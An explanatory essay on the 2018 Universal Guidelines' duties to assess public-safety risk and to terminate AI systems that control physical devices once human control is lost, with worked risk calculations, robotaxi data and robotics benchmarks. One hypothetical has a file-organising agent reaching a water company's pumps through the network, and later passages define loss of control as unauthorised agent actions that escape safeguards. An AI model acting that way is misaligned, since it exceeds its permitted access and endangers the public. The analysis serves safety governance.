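# Public safety obligations for AI systems that control physical devices, and the duty to terminate when human control is lost

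## Two obligations in the 2018 Universal Guidelines for Artificial Intelligence

Artificial intelligence (AI) increasingly controls physical machines, including cars, drones, warehouse robots and valves in industrial plants. A fault in such a system can injure people, including passers-by who never agreed to its use. Lawmakers and engineers therefore have to decide what an organisation owes the public before it puts such a machine into service, and what it must do if people lose control of it.

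*Universal Guidelines for Artificial Intelligence* (2018), which the civil-society coalition The Public Voice issued in Brussels on 23 October, lists twelve principles. Most concern automated decisions about people, such as who gets a job or a loan, but the eighth and twelfth apply more broadly. The eighth, the Public Safety Obligation, covers AI systems that "direct or control physical devices". Institutions have to assess how deploying such a system could endanger the public, and they have to "implement safety controls". The twelfth, the Termination Obligation, places the institution behind an AI system under "an affirmative obligation" to terminate it once "human control of the system is no longer possible". In law, an affirmative obligation is a duty to act rather than to refrain from acting.

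The coalition launched the guidelines at the annual international conference of data protection commissioners. Marc Rotenberg, who helped draft the text and was then president of the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a research centre in Washington, described it in EPIC's *Universal Guidelines for Artificial Intelligence Announced in Brussels* (2018) as a way to "protect the rights of the individual". The coalition's reference list reflects this focus on privacy and individual rights. It consists of privacy laws, AI ethics statements and popular books on algorithms, and contains no machinery safety standards, although engineers had been writing them for decades.

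The guidelines are recommendations, not law, so an organisation may follow them, ignore them or follow them in part. Roger Clarke, an Australian consultant who collected 22 sets of AI principles, wrote in *Principles for AI* (2019) that such documents "impose no actual obligations on any organisation" and that nobody can enforce them. He thought any influence they had would come from the threat of public disquiet. He also counted how many of 50 principles for responsible AI each set reflected at least modestly. The Universal Guidelines scored 14, compared with 5 for Microsoft's principles and 37 for the European Commission's guidelines of April 2019, but these scores measure coverage, not legal force. The Public Voice did not claim that the guidelines were legally binding. It asked governments to write them into national law and international agreements, and asked designers to build them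 into systems.

### A delivery robot under both duties

A delivery robot, for example, is a knee-high machine on wheels that carries groceries along the pavement. Its sensors, mainly cameras and a satellite-positioning receiver, measure the surroundings. Its controller, a computer that runs the AI software, turns the measurements into commands. Its actuators, the wheel motors and brakes, carry out the commands. When a pedestrian steps out, the camera records her, the software classifies the shape as a person and predicts her path, and the controller sends a command to apply the brakes. A fault at any of these steps can cause a collision. A robot with no broken parts can also cause one if its software misreads a person on crutches.

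A hazard is a possible source of harm, such as thirty kilograms of moving metal or a battery that could catch fire. Risk combines how likely the harm is with how severe it would be. The same robot, with the same hazards, poses a small risk on a closed campus at night and a larger one outside a primary school when lessons end. The Public Safety Obligation refers to risks from "deployment", which depend on where and when the robot operates. An assessment on a test track would miss most of the factors that determine the risk outside the school.

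The robot may involve two companies. The provider develops the AI system or puts it on the market, and the deployer, perhaps a supermarket chain, uses it. The Public Voice used neither term. It placed primary responsibility on "institutions" that "fund, develop, and deploy" AI systems, so an investor could in principle share it. The termination duty falls on whoever "established" the system, which could mean the provider, the deployer or both. If the supermarket noticed that its robots were ignoring commands, but only the provider had the technical means to stop them, each company could claim that the duty was the other's, and the text would not settle the dispute.

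The two obligations also differ in scope. The public safety obligation applies only where an AI system acts on a device, though the word "direct" is broad enough that it would probably cover a dispatch program that sends robots to addresses without commanding their motors. The termination duty covers any AI system within the scope of the guidelines, which The Public Voice restricted to systems that affect people's rights. Three days after the launch, EPIC's *Comments of the Electronic Privacy Information Center* (2018) urged the US National Science Foundation to adopt the guidelines and enforce them in the research it funded. The comments applied the termination duty to decision-support systems as well as autonomous ones, so a program that advises judges on sentencing would fall under it. They also mentioned termination as a possible response to a model that performs poorly in a new setting,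 with recalibration on fresh data as the alternative. People may still be able to switch off such a model, so EPIC, which supported the guidelines, used "termination" for more than loss of control.

The approach to the Science Foundation also points to a way to make a guideline binding without a statute. A public funder can make compliance a condition of its grants, and a city can do the same in a contract for delivery robots. The obligation then binds only the grant recipient or contractor, and only while the agreement is in effect.

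### The draft, the final text and the memorandum

Two weeks before the launch, the coalition was still inviting comments on a draft. That draft, which The Public Voice dated 9 October 2018, differs from the final text on both obligations.

The draft's Public Safety Obligation required institutions only to assess risks. An institution could have complied by studying the dangers of its delivery robot and changing nothing. The final version added the words "and implement safety controls". It also added a general requirement that an institution should deploy an AI system only after an adequate evaluation of its purpose, benefits and risks. Together, the additions require institutions to act on their findings, although the text sets no standard for how good the controls must be.

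The draft termination duty required an institution to terminate a system "if it will lose control of the system". The final version applies when human control "is no longer possible", so the trigger is now a loss that has already happened rather than a foreseen one. The final version also refers to human control in general instead of the institution's control. The coalition gave no reason for either change.

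The Public Voice published an explanatory memorandum with the final text, and this is the nearest thing to an official interpretation. In it, the coalition explained that it chose "institution" over the more familiar "organization" to emphasize that the obligations are permanent and ongoing. The word came from data protection rules, which traditionally pair the duties of institutions with the rights of individuals. The coalition wanted assessment both before and during deployment. A delivery robot would therefore need further assessment after it starts work, since its risk changes with a software update, a new route or icy weather.

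The memorandum is strictest about what should follow from an assessment. If the assessment reveals substantial risks, such as risks to public safety or cybersecurity, "the project should not move forward". It is unclear whether the coalition meant the risk before or after safety controls are added. Almost any machine that moves among people poses a substantial risk without brakes, so if the test applies before controls are added, hardly any robot could pass and the duty to implement controls would have little purpose. It makes more sense to apply the test to the risk that remains once the controls are in place. The memorandum's milder sentence on public safety, which requires institutions to assess risks and take precautions "as appropriate", reads the same way. The coalition gave no threshold for "substantial" under either reading.

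Another guideline, the Right to Human Determination, entitles individuals to a final decision by a person. The coalition conceded that in many instances, including the operation of an autonomous vehicle, it would be neither possible nor practical to insert a human decision before the automated one. The right therefore becomes a requirement that a person assess the outcome after the system has failed. The coalition did not discuss what this implies for termination. If human control meant approving every action, an autonomous vehicle would be outside human control as soon as it started moving, and its owner would have to terminate it at once. The coalition plainly did not intend that, so control must mean something less strict, such as the ability to supervise and step in.

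The memorandum explains the termination obligation in three short sentences. The first calls it "the ultimate statement of accountability for an AI system". The other two say that systems must remain within human control and that an institution should terminate a system when this is no longer possible, which comes close to repeating the rule. The coalition wrote that the guidelines included principles "not previously found in similar policy frameworks". It did not name them, but termination is a likely candidate. The memorandum also cites the Asilomar AI Principles, a 2017 list from the Future of Life Institute. Clarke reprints the list's principle on human control, which leaves people to choose how and whether to delegate decisions to AI systems but does not cover what they should do if they can no longer take the delegation back.

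### The OECD principle and the campaign for adoption

The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), an intergovernmental body of mostly wealthy democracies, and several other countries agreed AI principles on 22 May 2019. Blinken Open Society Archives' *OECD Principles on Artificial Intelligence* describes them as the first international standard for AI. When the OECD revised them in May 2024, it added a closely related rule that mechanisms should exist, as appropriate, so that people can override, repair or safely decommission AI systems that risk causing undue harm or show undesired behaviour.

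The OECD principle says that the means to intervene should exist, while the Termination Obligation requires the institution to actually end the system. The OECD principle also applies earlier, when a robot has begun to mount kerbs unexpectedly but its operators can still stop it. Under that principle, an operator could take over the steering or withdraw the robot for repair, whereas the 2018 text provides only for termination. By including the word "safely", the OECD also recognises that a shutdown can itself do harm, which The Public Voice did not mention.

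Neither text is enough by itself. A supermarket could satisfy the OECD principle with a good stop mechanism that nobody is obliged to use, and a duty to terminate does little if a company's robots have no such mechanism. The OECD principles are not legally binding either, and a reluctant company could dispute what "as appropriate" requires. They do have government backing, which the Universal Guidelines had to seek from outside.

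The guidelines' support came mostly from civil society and academia. On the day of the launch, EPIC counted more than 150 experts and 40 non-governmental organisations from 30 countries, including the American Association for the Advancement of Science, the European consumer organisation BEUC and the former chess champion Garry Kasparov. Giovanni Buttarelli, the European Data Protection Supervisor, endorsed the text the same day. By the time of the OECD's decision, the total had passed 250 experts and 60 organisations. The count deserves some caution because the 2018 list of organisations includes an entry from Fiji that is a random string of letters and digits, which suggests that not every signature was checked.

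Rotenberg went on to found the Center for AI and Digital Policy (CAIDP), a Washington group that has become the guidelines' main advocate. CAIDP reopened them for endorsement on their fifth anniversary, and in *Universal Guidelines for AI* (2023) it claimed that national laws and international frameworks had adopted many of the principles. CAIDP has an interest in making that claim, and it did not list the principles or laws it meant. Many of the existing rules that require people to be able to stop certain machines are older than the guidelines.

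CAIDP has also pressed the United Nations, asking its advisory body on AI to support the guidelines in 2023 and calling on member states to implement them in 2025. Its recommendations to the General Assembly in September 2025 included calls to set "red lines" against AI systems that undermine human rights "and terminate those in use", and to ban lethal autonomous weapons. This demand bases termination on harm to human rights rather than loss of human control. It could therefore cover a mass-surveillance system that works exactly as its owner intends, which the 2018 obligation would not. A runaway delivery robot would more likely fall under the 2018 obligation alone.

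The emphasis on prohibitions has lasted. In January 2026, Rotenberg (2026) again argued for limits that authorities can enforce, in *Resilience requires clear limits, enforceable governance frameworks and meaningful avenues*. In July 2026, CAIDP still listed the guidelines first among the governance frameworks on its home page, ahead of UNESCO's recommendation on AI ethics and the Council of Europe's AI treaty.

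### What the text leaves undefined

A legislator who copied the Termination Obligation into a statute would have to supply most of its content. The text does not define "human control" or specify whose control counts. If a thief takes over the delivery robot and steers it from a laptop, a human still controls it, but the supermarket does not. It is also unclear whether control is lost when the radio link drops for two seconds, or when the robot still obeys but nobody is watching.

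"Terminate" is just as open to interpretation. It might mean cutting the power to one robot, withdrawing the whole fleet or deleting the software, and a robot that loses power halfway across a road may be more dangerous than one that keeps going. The obligation also sets no time limit. At six kilometres an hour the robot covers a hundred metres in a minute, so requiring termination immediately would be very different from requiring it within the hour.

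The coalition did not specify who must prove whether human control has been lost. An institution has a reason to insist that it is still in control, and an injured pedestrian has no access to the data that would show otherwise. In its comments to the Science Foundation, EPIC called for research on assessment tools "to determine loss of autonomy", by which it presumably meant loss of human control. Evidently, in 2018 it did not consider the problem of measuring that loss solved. The guidelines also include no sanctions and name no authority that could impose them or switch the system off if the institution fails to.

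## Assessing the public safety risk of AI that controls a device

Before an institution can assess the danger of an AI system, it has to know whether the public safety obligation applies. The 2018 guidelines apply the obligation to systems that "direct or control physical devices" but don't define "direct" or "control". A robotaxi is clearly covered. It is harder to tell whether the obligation covers a system that acts on a machine only through a second program, or through a person who always agrees with it.

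### Which systems direct or control a device

One workable test is to trace the path from the system's output to an actuator, such as a motor or valve. The system controls the device if its output changes what the actuator does and no person has a real chance to reject that output first. It directs the device if its output sets a goal and other software works out the movements. A robotaxi's software clearly controls the car, since it steers and brakes with nobody in the driver's seat.

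An insulin pump that reads a glucose sensor and adjusts the dose every few minutes also meets the test, because its motor delivers whatever dose the software calculates. But many pumps calculate the dose with conventional control formulas, which may not count as AI. A manufacturer could also argue that public safety is not at stake, because an overdose harms the patient rather than bystanders. That argument is weaker once thousands of patients receive the same software update.

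Language models now direct robots too. *Introducing Gemini Robotics ER 2* (Hansen and Xu, 2026) describes a Google model that serves as a "high-level brain", planning the steps of a task and leaving the motor commands to a second model. It outputs only text, but that text determines which shelf a humanoid robot walks to. The model card, *Gemini Robotics ER 2* (Google DeepMind, 2026), forbids users to rely on the company's robotics models for safety-critical work, including healthcare, transport and anything else where a malfunction could foreseeably injure someone. A warehouse operator that connects the model to a heavy robot working among staff may therefore be using it in a way that Google has excluded. Most of the assessment falls to the operator anyway, because Google does not know the robot, the building or the people in it.

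Suppose a program recommends how much each power station on a grid should generate, and the operators, who formally make the decisions, accept every recommendation. They may have stopped checking, or the recommendations may all be good. An assessor could measure how long the operators spend on each recommendation and find out whether they have the data to disagree. A trainer could also add a wrong recommendation to the queue. If the operators accept that one too, the program is in effect directing the power stations.

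The hardest case is a software agent that gains access to an industrial controller it was never meant to use. Suppose a water company deploys an agent to organize its files, and the agent finds a route through the network to the pumps. The agent controlled no physical device when it was deployed, so on a literal reading, no assessment was required until the danger already existed. Machine designers already have to consider foreseeable misuse of a machine as well as its intended use. By the same logic, the water company should work out which devices the agent could reach with its passwords and network access, then either cut off that access or assess the agent as a controller of pumps.

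As adopted in 2024, the European Union's AI Act defines a "safety component" as a part of a product or AI system that fulfils a safety function, or whose failure or malfunction endangers people or property. The definition depends on the consequences of failure, not on whether the system commands anything. A camera system that alerts lifeguards to a drowning swimmer is a safety component, even though it moves nothing. A program that chooses the order in which a caged robot stacks boxes is probably not one, because a poor order wastes time but endangers nobody.

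The grid program shows a gap in the European approach. The Act classifies safety components in electricity supply as high-risk, but its preamble describes them as systems that protect infrastructure without being necessary for it to function. A program that runs the daily dispatch could fall outside that description, even though a bad schedule could black out a city. The 2018 phrase covers the dispatch program but not the drowning alarm, so a legislator who wanted to cover both would have to combine the two tests.

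### From operating limits to a safety case

ISO 12100, the international standard on risk assessment for machinery, sets out the steps that most engineers follow. The assessor begins by defining the limits of the machine, and the rest of the assessment is valid only within them. These limits cover what the machine is for, how people might foreseeably misuse it, where and for how long it will run, and who will be nearby. Developers of automated vehicles call the permitted conditions the operational design domain, which might be dry city streets at speeds below 70 kilometres an hour.

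The assessor next identifies hazards by going through each phase of the machine's life, including set-up, cleaning and repair, and listing what could hurt someone. For example, a mobile robot could crush a person against a rack, drop its load or catch fire while charging. The assessor then estimates the severity and likelihood of harm from each hazard. Likelihood depends on how often and how long people are exposed, how probable the dangerous event is, and whether a person could get out of the way.

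If the risk is too high, the designer has to reduce it in a fixed order: first by changing the design, then by adding guards and protective devices, and only then through warnings and training, which depend on people paying attention. The assessor estimates the risk again after each measure, because the measure can create new hazards. For example, a robot that brakes hard for pedestrians may throw its load at them. Someone then has to decide whether to accept the risk that remains, called the residual risk.

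Some regulators have published numbers for that decision, although ISO 12100 contains none. Britain's Health and Safety Executive treats a yearly risk of death of 1 in 1,000 as the most a worker should face and 1 in 10,000 as the most an activity should impose on the public. It regards a risk below 1 in a million as broadly acceptable. Between these levels, an employer has to keep reducing the risk until further measures would cost grossly more than they are worth.

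For autonomous products, the developer usually sets out the full argument that the product is safe in a safety case. Under UL 4600, a standard that the American safety organisation UL first issued in 2020, a safety case should contain claims about safety, evidence, and the reasoning that connects them. For example, a developer might claim that a robot will not strike a person at more than walking pace, and give brake tests and records of near misses as evidence. The developer then has to explain why tests on a dry floor support a claim about a loading bay where rain blows in.

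UL 4600 does not set an acceptable level of risk or prescribe particular tests. The developer writes its own safety case, which gives it an incentive to gather favourable evidence and overlook the rest. The standard's main protections are long lists of topics that the developer must address or justify leaving out, an independent assessor, and measurements after release that would reveal a false assumption. For example, if a safety case assumes ten encounters with people an hour and the arrival of seasonal staff doubles that rate, the developer has to reopen the case.

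Waymo, the robotaxi company owned by Google's parent Alphabet, uses a safety case to decide whether a version of its driving software is ready to run without a human driver. Its standard is the "absence of unreasonable risk". This use of a safety case comes close to what The Public Voice called for in 2018, when it wrote that a central purpose of assessment was to determine whether an AI system should be established at all. A safety case can serve that purpose only if the company withholds the software when the case is weak.

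### A warehouse robot in numbers

The figures in this example are invented, but the method is the usual one. A robot weighs 300 kilograms with its load and travels at 1.5 metres per second in aisles where people pick orders. It runs 4,000 hours a year and passes close to a person ten times an hour, which makes 40,000 encounters a year. Its AI software fails to detect the person once in 10,000 encounters. One undetected person in four cannot get clear, and one collision in ten causes a serious injury.

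Multiplying these figures gives 0.1 serious injuries per robot per year, or one every ten years. A fleet of fifty such robots would seriously injure five people a year. If the company sets its limit at one serious injury per 10,000 robot-years, which is one every 200 years for the fleet, it has to cut the risk by a factor of 1,000.

The company first changes the design, using a new layout with separate times for robots and pickers to reduce encounters to two an hour. It also lowers the top speed to one metre per second. If the robot takes 0.3 seconds to react and slows by 1.5 metres per second every second, it now needs 0.63 metres to stop instead of 1.2. A person standing 0.8 metres away when the robot starts to react would be safe only at the lower speed. Suppose that, at this speed, only one person in eight fails to get clear and one collision in twenty causes a serious injury. The risk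 falls twentyfold, so the company still needs to reduce it by another factor of 50.

The company therefore adds a laser scanner that cuts the drive when anything enters the zone ahead, regardless of the AI software's output. To reduce the risk by a factor of 50, the scanner and brakes together must fail no more than once in every 50 times they are needed. The company chooses equipment that it expects to fail once in 100 times, and it needs separate evidence for that figure, based on the engineering of reliable stop functions.

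| Per robot and year | Original plan | New layout and lower speed | Scanner added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Close encounters with people | 40,000 | 8,000 | 8,000 |
| Software misses the person (1 in 10,000) | 4 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Scanner also fails to stop the robot (1 in 100) | – | – | 0.008 |
| Person cannot get clear (1 in 4, later 1 in 8) | 1 | 0.1 | 0.001 |
| Serious injury (1 in 10, later 1 in 20) | 0.1 | 0.005 | 0.00005 |

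The result is half the permitted risk, but it assumes that the software and the scanner fail independently. This kind of scanner typically sweeps a flat plane near the floor, so it cannot detect a picker who leans out from a shelf above the beam. The camera may miss the same picker because half of his body is hidden. If the scanner cannot detect one in twenty of the people whom the software misses, the risk rises to at least 0.00025, two and a half times the limit. The assessor should therefore spend more effort on finding situations in which both sensors fail than on refining the other figures.

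### Accidents in which nothing breaks

The table also assumes that every collision begins with an error or a failed part. Nancy Leveson, an engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, developed System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) for accidents in which all the parts work as intended but interact unsafely.

An STPA analyst first names the losses to prevent and the dangerous states that could lead to them, such as a moving robot with a person inside its stopping distance. The analyst then diagrams who or what controls what. In the warehouse, fleet software assigns routes, each robot's controller drives its motors, and a supervisor opens aisles to staff or closes them. Next, the analyst considers four ways each command could be unsafe. It may be missing when needed, or given when it does harm. It may come too early, too late or in the wrong order. A command that lasts, such as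 braking, may also end too soon or go on too long. Finally, the analyst looks for causes of each unsafe case.

In this analysis, even "stop" can be an unsafe command. If it comes too late, the robot can hit someone, and if it holds the robot in front of a fire exit for too long, people can be trapped inside. Or suppose the supervisor reopens aisle 7 to pickers at two o'clock, but the fleet software refreshes its map only every ten minutes. The software could keep sending robots down the aisle at full speed for up to ten minutes. The supervisor has followed the procedure and every device meets its specification, so a table of failure rates would not reveal the problem. More reliable sensors would be an expensive fix. It would be cheaper to keep the aisle closed until every robot has confirmed the new speed limit.

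STPA does not produce probabilities, so an analyst can use it to identify the aisle problem but not to determine whether the warehouse meets its limit of one serious injury in 10,000 robot-years. The quality of the result also depends on the diagram. An analyst who leaves out the cleaning contractor will not find the accident involving the contractor. It makes sense to use STPA to find the scenarios and then estimate their probabilities where data exist.

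### How much testing can prove

Suppose a developer runs n trials and sees no failures. If the true probability of failure is p, the chance of this result is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound on p is the value that makes this chance 5%. For small p, the bound is about 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is very close to −3. After 300 trials without a failure, the developer can claim with 95% confidence that the failure rate is no higher than 1%.

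The warehouse company can use this to check its figures. To support a miss rate of 1 in 10,000, it needs 30,000 encounters without a miss, which one robot under the original plan would complete in 3,000 hours. To support the final limit directly, it would need 30,000 robot-years without a serious injury, which would take its fleet of fifty 600 years. Because that is impractical, the company has to test each link in the chain separately and multiply the results, which is why the independence assumption is so important.

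Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, applied the same arithmetic to automated cars in 2016. Human drivers in the United States caused 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. Dividing 3 by that rate gives about 275 million miles, the distance automated cars would have to drive without a death to show with 95% confidence that they were no worse. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would take twelve and a half years to drive that far. If one death occurred, the distance would rise to roughly 435 million miles. To estimate the cars' actual fatality rate to within 20%, they would have to drive 8.8 billion miles.

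These figures are minimums, because the bound holds only if the trials resemble later use and the system stays the same. Strictly speaking, a developer that updates its software every few weeks has to restart the count after each update.

### What the robotaxi record shows

Waymo's vehicles had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver by the end of June 2026, almost exactly the distance in the RAND calculation. At the human fatality rate that Kalra and Paddock used, about three deaths would be expected over that distance, which is too few for a firm comparison. Waymo acknowledges that it has not yet driven far enough for a statistically significant result on deaths, and it counts fatal crashes together with serious injuries instead of reporting them separately.

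The evidence is much stronger for crashes that cause serious injury or death. Waymo calculates that its cars had 55 fewer of these crashes, or 95% fewer, than average human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same areas. That implies about three crashes for Waymo and 58 for human drivers. Luck may have kept Waymo's count low, but the 95% confidence interval for an observed count of three extends only to about nine. The company also reports 82% fewer crashes that injured anyone and 93% fewer that injured a pedestrian.

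A large difference in rates can show up early, even though Waymo's total distance is tiny beside the trillions of miles that Americans drive each year. As Waymo correctly points out, when one group is far larger than the other, the uncertainty comes almost entirely from the number of events in the smaller group. Comparing with a whole country instead of a few cities would therefore hardly change the margin of error.

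The comparison covers surface streets in five areas, with no motorways and almost no snow, so the result may not extend to other conditions. Even among these areas, the benefit depends heavily on location, and it also depends on the type of collision. The service had 65% fewer injury crashes than human drivers in Los Angeles and 90% fewer in San Francisco. Waymo reports 96% fewer injury crashes with other vehicles at intersections but only 48% fewer front-to-rear collisions, which make up almost half of its remaining injury crashes. Waymo does not publish who was at fault.

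Waymo did the analysis itself, but other researchers can check much of it. The crash counts come from reports that federal rules require, and Waymo publishes the data and has put its method through peer review. It raises the human figure for injury crashes, using a federal estimate that 32% are not reported to police. It does not adjust the figure for serious injuries, which if anything makes the comparison less favorable to Waymo. The human average also includes drunk and distracted drivers. A comparison with sober, attentive drivers would be more demanding, but nobody records how many miles they drive.

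Waymo pools the miles driven by all its software versions because separating them would leave too few crashes per version. The crash record therefore describes the service over several years and includes little data on the newest version. Waymo accepts this limit. It uses crash data as a check after the fact and relies on the safety case to decide whether a new version is safe enough to release.

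Simulation can fill part of the gap by testing rare events without waiting for them to happen. Waymo reconstructed fatal crashes from Chandler, Arizona, and replaced one of the human drivers with its own software. The software avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who had started it, and 82% when it replaced the other driver. These results depend on how accurately the simulation models physics and the behaviour of everyone else on the road.

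### What learned components change

Conventional safety engineering tests a device against a specification, such as that a valve must open above eight bar. A neural network learns to recognize pedestrians from examples. There is no complete specification to test it against, because nobody can write down what every pedestrian looks like in a form that a computer could check.

An AI system's errors are also more likely to occur together than mechanical failures are. Mechanical parts wear out at different times, but fifty robots with the same software will all misread the same reflective jacket in the same light. This undermines the 3/n calculation, which assumes independent trials. Thirty thousand encounters with the same forty pickers in the same uniform are far from independent, and they provide almost no evidence about how the robots will respond to a visitor in a wheelchair. Retraining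 can also fix one error and introduce another in a case that the old version handled well.

ISO/IEC TR 5469, a 2024 technical report, was the first international guidance on combining AI with functional safety, the engineering of protective functions such as the scanner's stop. It sorts uses of AI by their role, from systems that carry out a safety function to systems kept separate from safety functions so that they cannot affect them. It also sorts AI technology into three classes. Existing safety standards are sufficient for the first class. They leave gaps in the second that additional methods can close, and no known methods are adequate for the third. The report also describes a workaround, in which a conventional safety function supervises equipment that AI controls. The warehouse company did this when it added the scanner.

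The report gives guidance but sets no requirements. The same standards bodies have been developing a successor, ISO/IEC TS 22440, that would set them. ISO/PAS 8800, also from 2024, extends the established car-safety standards to AI in road vehicles. Its most practical change is to treat training and test data as safety-related items. A developer has to specify what the data should cover, look for gaps and keep checking after release whether the data still match road conditions. If the data include few people on crutches, for example, the developer should find this in its own records before it causes an accident.

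### Benchmarks for robot-directing models

A scanner that measures distance cannot detect that a cup is hot or that the person reaching for it is three years old. Sermanet, Majumdar and colleagues (2025), in *Generating Robot Constitutions & Benchmarks for Semantic Safety*, call the common sense needed to recognise such hazards "semantic safety". Their examples include not serving peanuts to someone with an allergy and not leaving a soft toy on a hot stove. The Google DeepMind group built a set of tests called ASIMOV, partly from hospital injury reports, and tried to improve the model's behaviour by placing written rules at the start of its instructions. With the best set of rules, the model's answers matched human judgments in 84.3% of cases.

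A second version of the benchmark, described in *Can AI Perceive Physical Danger and Intervene?* (Jindal, Kalashnikov and colleagues, 2025), has harder questions. The researchers drew on emergency-department records from about 100 American hospitals, had five people rate each scenario, and tested the leading models of September 2025. On written scenarios, the three largest models correctly named the most likely injury 92.3% of the time on average. The best score fell to 74% when the models had to judge how a proposed action would change the risk. GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 were much worse at recognising danger in videos than in text, and video is closer to what a robot's cameras supply.

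The models had the most trouble with the physical limits of a particular robot. Jindal and colleagues gave them a picture and a rule, such as a maximum weight per arm, and asked them to point to objects the robot could safely handle. The models broke the rule in between 38.6% and 75% of cases. Smaller models generally did worse across the benchmark. This matters because a robot that cannot wait for a response from a distant data centre has to run a small model on board.

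In one of the video tests, Jindal and colleagues asked for the last moment at which a robot could still have prevented the injury. Gemini 2.5 Pro was wrong by 0.75 seconds on average. At 1.5 metres per second, the warehouse robot travels 1.1 metres in that time, nearly its whole stopping distance.

Newer models score far higher, at least on the tests that their makers report. Hansen and Xu claim that Gemini Robotics ER 2 is significantly better at following safety instructions and detecting people nearby, but they give the scores only in a chart. Utomo (2026) reports scores of 97.9% and 93.0% respectively in *Gemini Robotics 2*, a blog post for a company that sells AI customer-support software. According to the same post, the previous model, which Google released in April 2026, scored 47.2% and 51.1%, and two general-purpose models from rival companies beat it on both tests. If these figures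 are right, a developer who chose the April model because it was made for robotics would have chosen badly.

A score of 93.0% would still mean seven errors in a hundred cases, while the warehouse stop function may fail in at most two. The comparison is rough, because some of the errors may be false alarms and the test scenes do not show the company's aisles, but it suggests that the model should not replace the scanner. Google's own design also has separate layers. *Gemini Robotics 1.5* (2025), the technical report on an earlier generation, describes combining semantic reasoning with lower-level physical systems such as collision avoidance.

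In July 2026 Google also introduced ASIMOV-Agentic, which tests a model that gives orders to other software. *Gemini Robotics 2 brings whole body intelligence to robots* (Parada, 2026) states that the test measures whether the model refuses unsafe commands, predicts that a task is impossible and asks a person for help when it is uncertain, but gives no scores. The announcement also states that the new model can bring a robot to a safe stop when someone comes too close, and calls this a key requirement of collaborative safety standards. The model card of the same month nevertheless rules out safety-critical uses, and an assessor should give the card more weight than the announcement.

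*ARC* (2026) makes the more general objection that a benchmark tests a model under test conditions and does not certify a complete robot or what that robot may do at a particular site. The paper promotes its own certification scheme, and the case for that scheme is stronger if benchmarks are insufficient, but the objection is still correct. The warehouse calculation depended on the aisle layout, the robot's speed and the height of the scanner beam, which no test of a language model includes.

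### Situations that nobody foresaw

A sceptic could still object that an assessor can only list situations that someone has thought of. AI systems operate in places where new situations keep arising, and the worst accident may come from a combination that nobody anticipated. If so, an assessment before deployment gives false reassurance, and requiring one achieves little.

Developers reply, first, that they can limit where the system operates. A robotaxi that stays off motorways and out of the snow encounters fewer unexpected situations, and a warehouse robot encounters fewer still. This helps only if the system detects that it has left its permitted conditions. Rain is easy to detect, but a temporary police order on a street that looks normal is much harder.

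They can also deploy in stages, starting on a closed site, then moving to supervised runs among the public, a few unsupervised machines and finally a fleet. By the 3/n rule, a thousand hours without a failure rule out, with 95% confidence, a failure rate above about three per thousand hours. That justifies a somewhat larger next stage but not a fleet of ten thousand. Each stage also puts people who never volunteered for a test at risk. Waymo defends early deployment with another RAND study, which found that releasing cars only slightly safer than human drivers would prevent more harm than waiting for much better ones. That finding assumes the cars are at least slightly safer, which nobody can know from experience when deployment begins.

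A better answer for many machines is to limit the harm they can do in any situation. A 30-kilogram delivery robot moving at six kilometres an hour carries about 40 joules of energy, roughly as much as a four-kilogram bag of shopping gains when it falls one metre. A two-tonne car at 50 kilometres an hour carries almost 5,000 times as much. A designer can also cap the insulin that a pump delivers in an hour, using a circuit that the dosing software cannot override. For such devices the assessor does not need a complete list of situations, because the cap applies in all of them. But a car that could never hurt anyone would be too slow to be useful, and a power grid has to carry enough energy to supply a city. The objection still largely holds for these machines, and the public's protection depends more on what people can still do once the machine is running.

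## When human control is lost, and whether a duty to terminate can still bind

People control a running machine if they can find out what it is doing, intervene before it does harm, and make the intervention take effect. If they lack any of these abilities, they have lost control. The 2018 guidelines contain no such definition, and Chin (2026), in *Reframing AI Loss of Control*, finds that even later work that discusses loss of control at length rarely establishes what control is. Chin defines control as the "setting and getting of goals", which people can lose by degrees, and concludes that loss of control has existed for a long time and does not require a superintelligent machine. That may well be true, but a duty to terminate needs a sharper test, because an institution has to be able to tell on which day, and sometimes in which second, the duty begins.

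### Knowing, intervening in time and prevailing

People can intervene in time only if d + r + s < h, where d is the time from the fault until somebody notices it, r is the time that person needs to decide and act, s is the time the machine takes to respond, and h is the time from the fault to the harm.

Suppose a delivery robot turns towards a busy road ten metres away at six kilometres an hour, so h is six seconds. The supervisor notices after three seconds and presses the stop button two seconds later, and the robot stops half a second after that, just short of the road. If the supervisor is looking at another robot and notices after four seconds instead, the robot is already in the traffic when it stops, even though every part of the stop system has worked.

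Published definitions of loss of control differ in how much control people must lose. *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (2025) quotes the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, which refers to humans losing the ability to "reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model". The word "or" suggests that losing one of these abilities is enough. The International AI Safety Report, an expert review led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, reserves the term for systems "outside of anyone's control, with no clear path to regaining control". If the robot's stop button is dead, its supervisor has lost control under the European definition but probably not under the Safety Report's, because somebody could still run after the robot and tip it over. *Signals in the Noise* (2026) cites an intermediate definition from the Institute for Security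 and Technology, an American think tank, under which control is lost when the operator can no longer prevent or constrain unintended outcomes, or return the system to an earlier safe state.

*The Missing Boundary* (2026) defines loss of control by events alone. An agent, meaning an AI system that carries out tasks on its own, is out of control if it takes an action that its operator has not authorised, the action changes something observable outside the agent, and no safeguard interrupts the change. An inspector could apply this test from records of what happened, without any theory of the agent's reasoning, which is an advantage in court. However, it would trigger termination late. If the robot's supervisor fell asleep, the company would have no duty to terminate until the robot did some damage. A test based on the three abilities would apply as soon as the supervisor fell asleep, but it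 also covers many harmless lapses.

### Tracking and tracing

The philosophers Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018) propose a different account of control in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*. They developed it for the debate on autonomous weapons but also meant it to apply to cars and care robots. The account sets two necessary conditions for control, which they call tracking and tracing.

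A system meets the tracking condition if it responds to the relevant facts and to the human moral reasons that matter in the circumstances, and continues to do so when the circumstances change. The philosophers illustrate this with an image classifier that told wolves from huskies without error. Researchers found that it relied on snow, which appeared in most of the wolf pictures, so it would have classified a husky standing in snow as a wolf. A delivery robot that had learned to recognise pedestrians by the grey pavement under their feet would have the same defect, and its owner might not discover this until the robot failed to recognise someone on grass.

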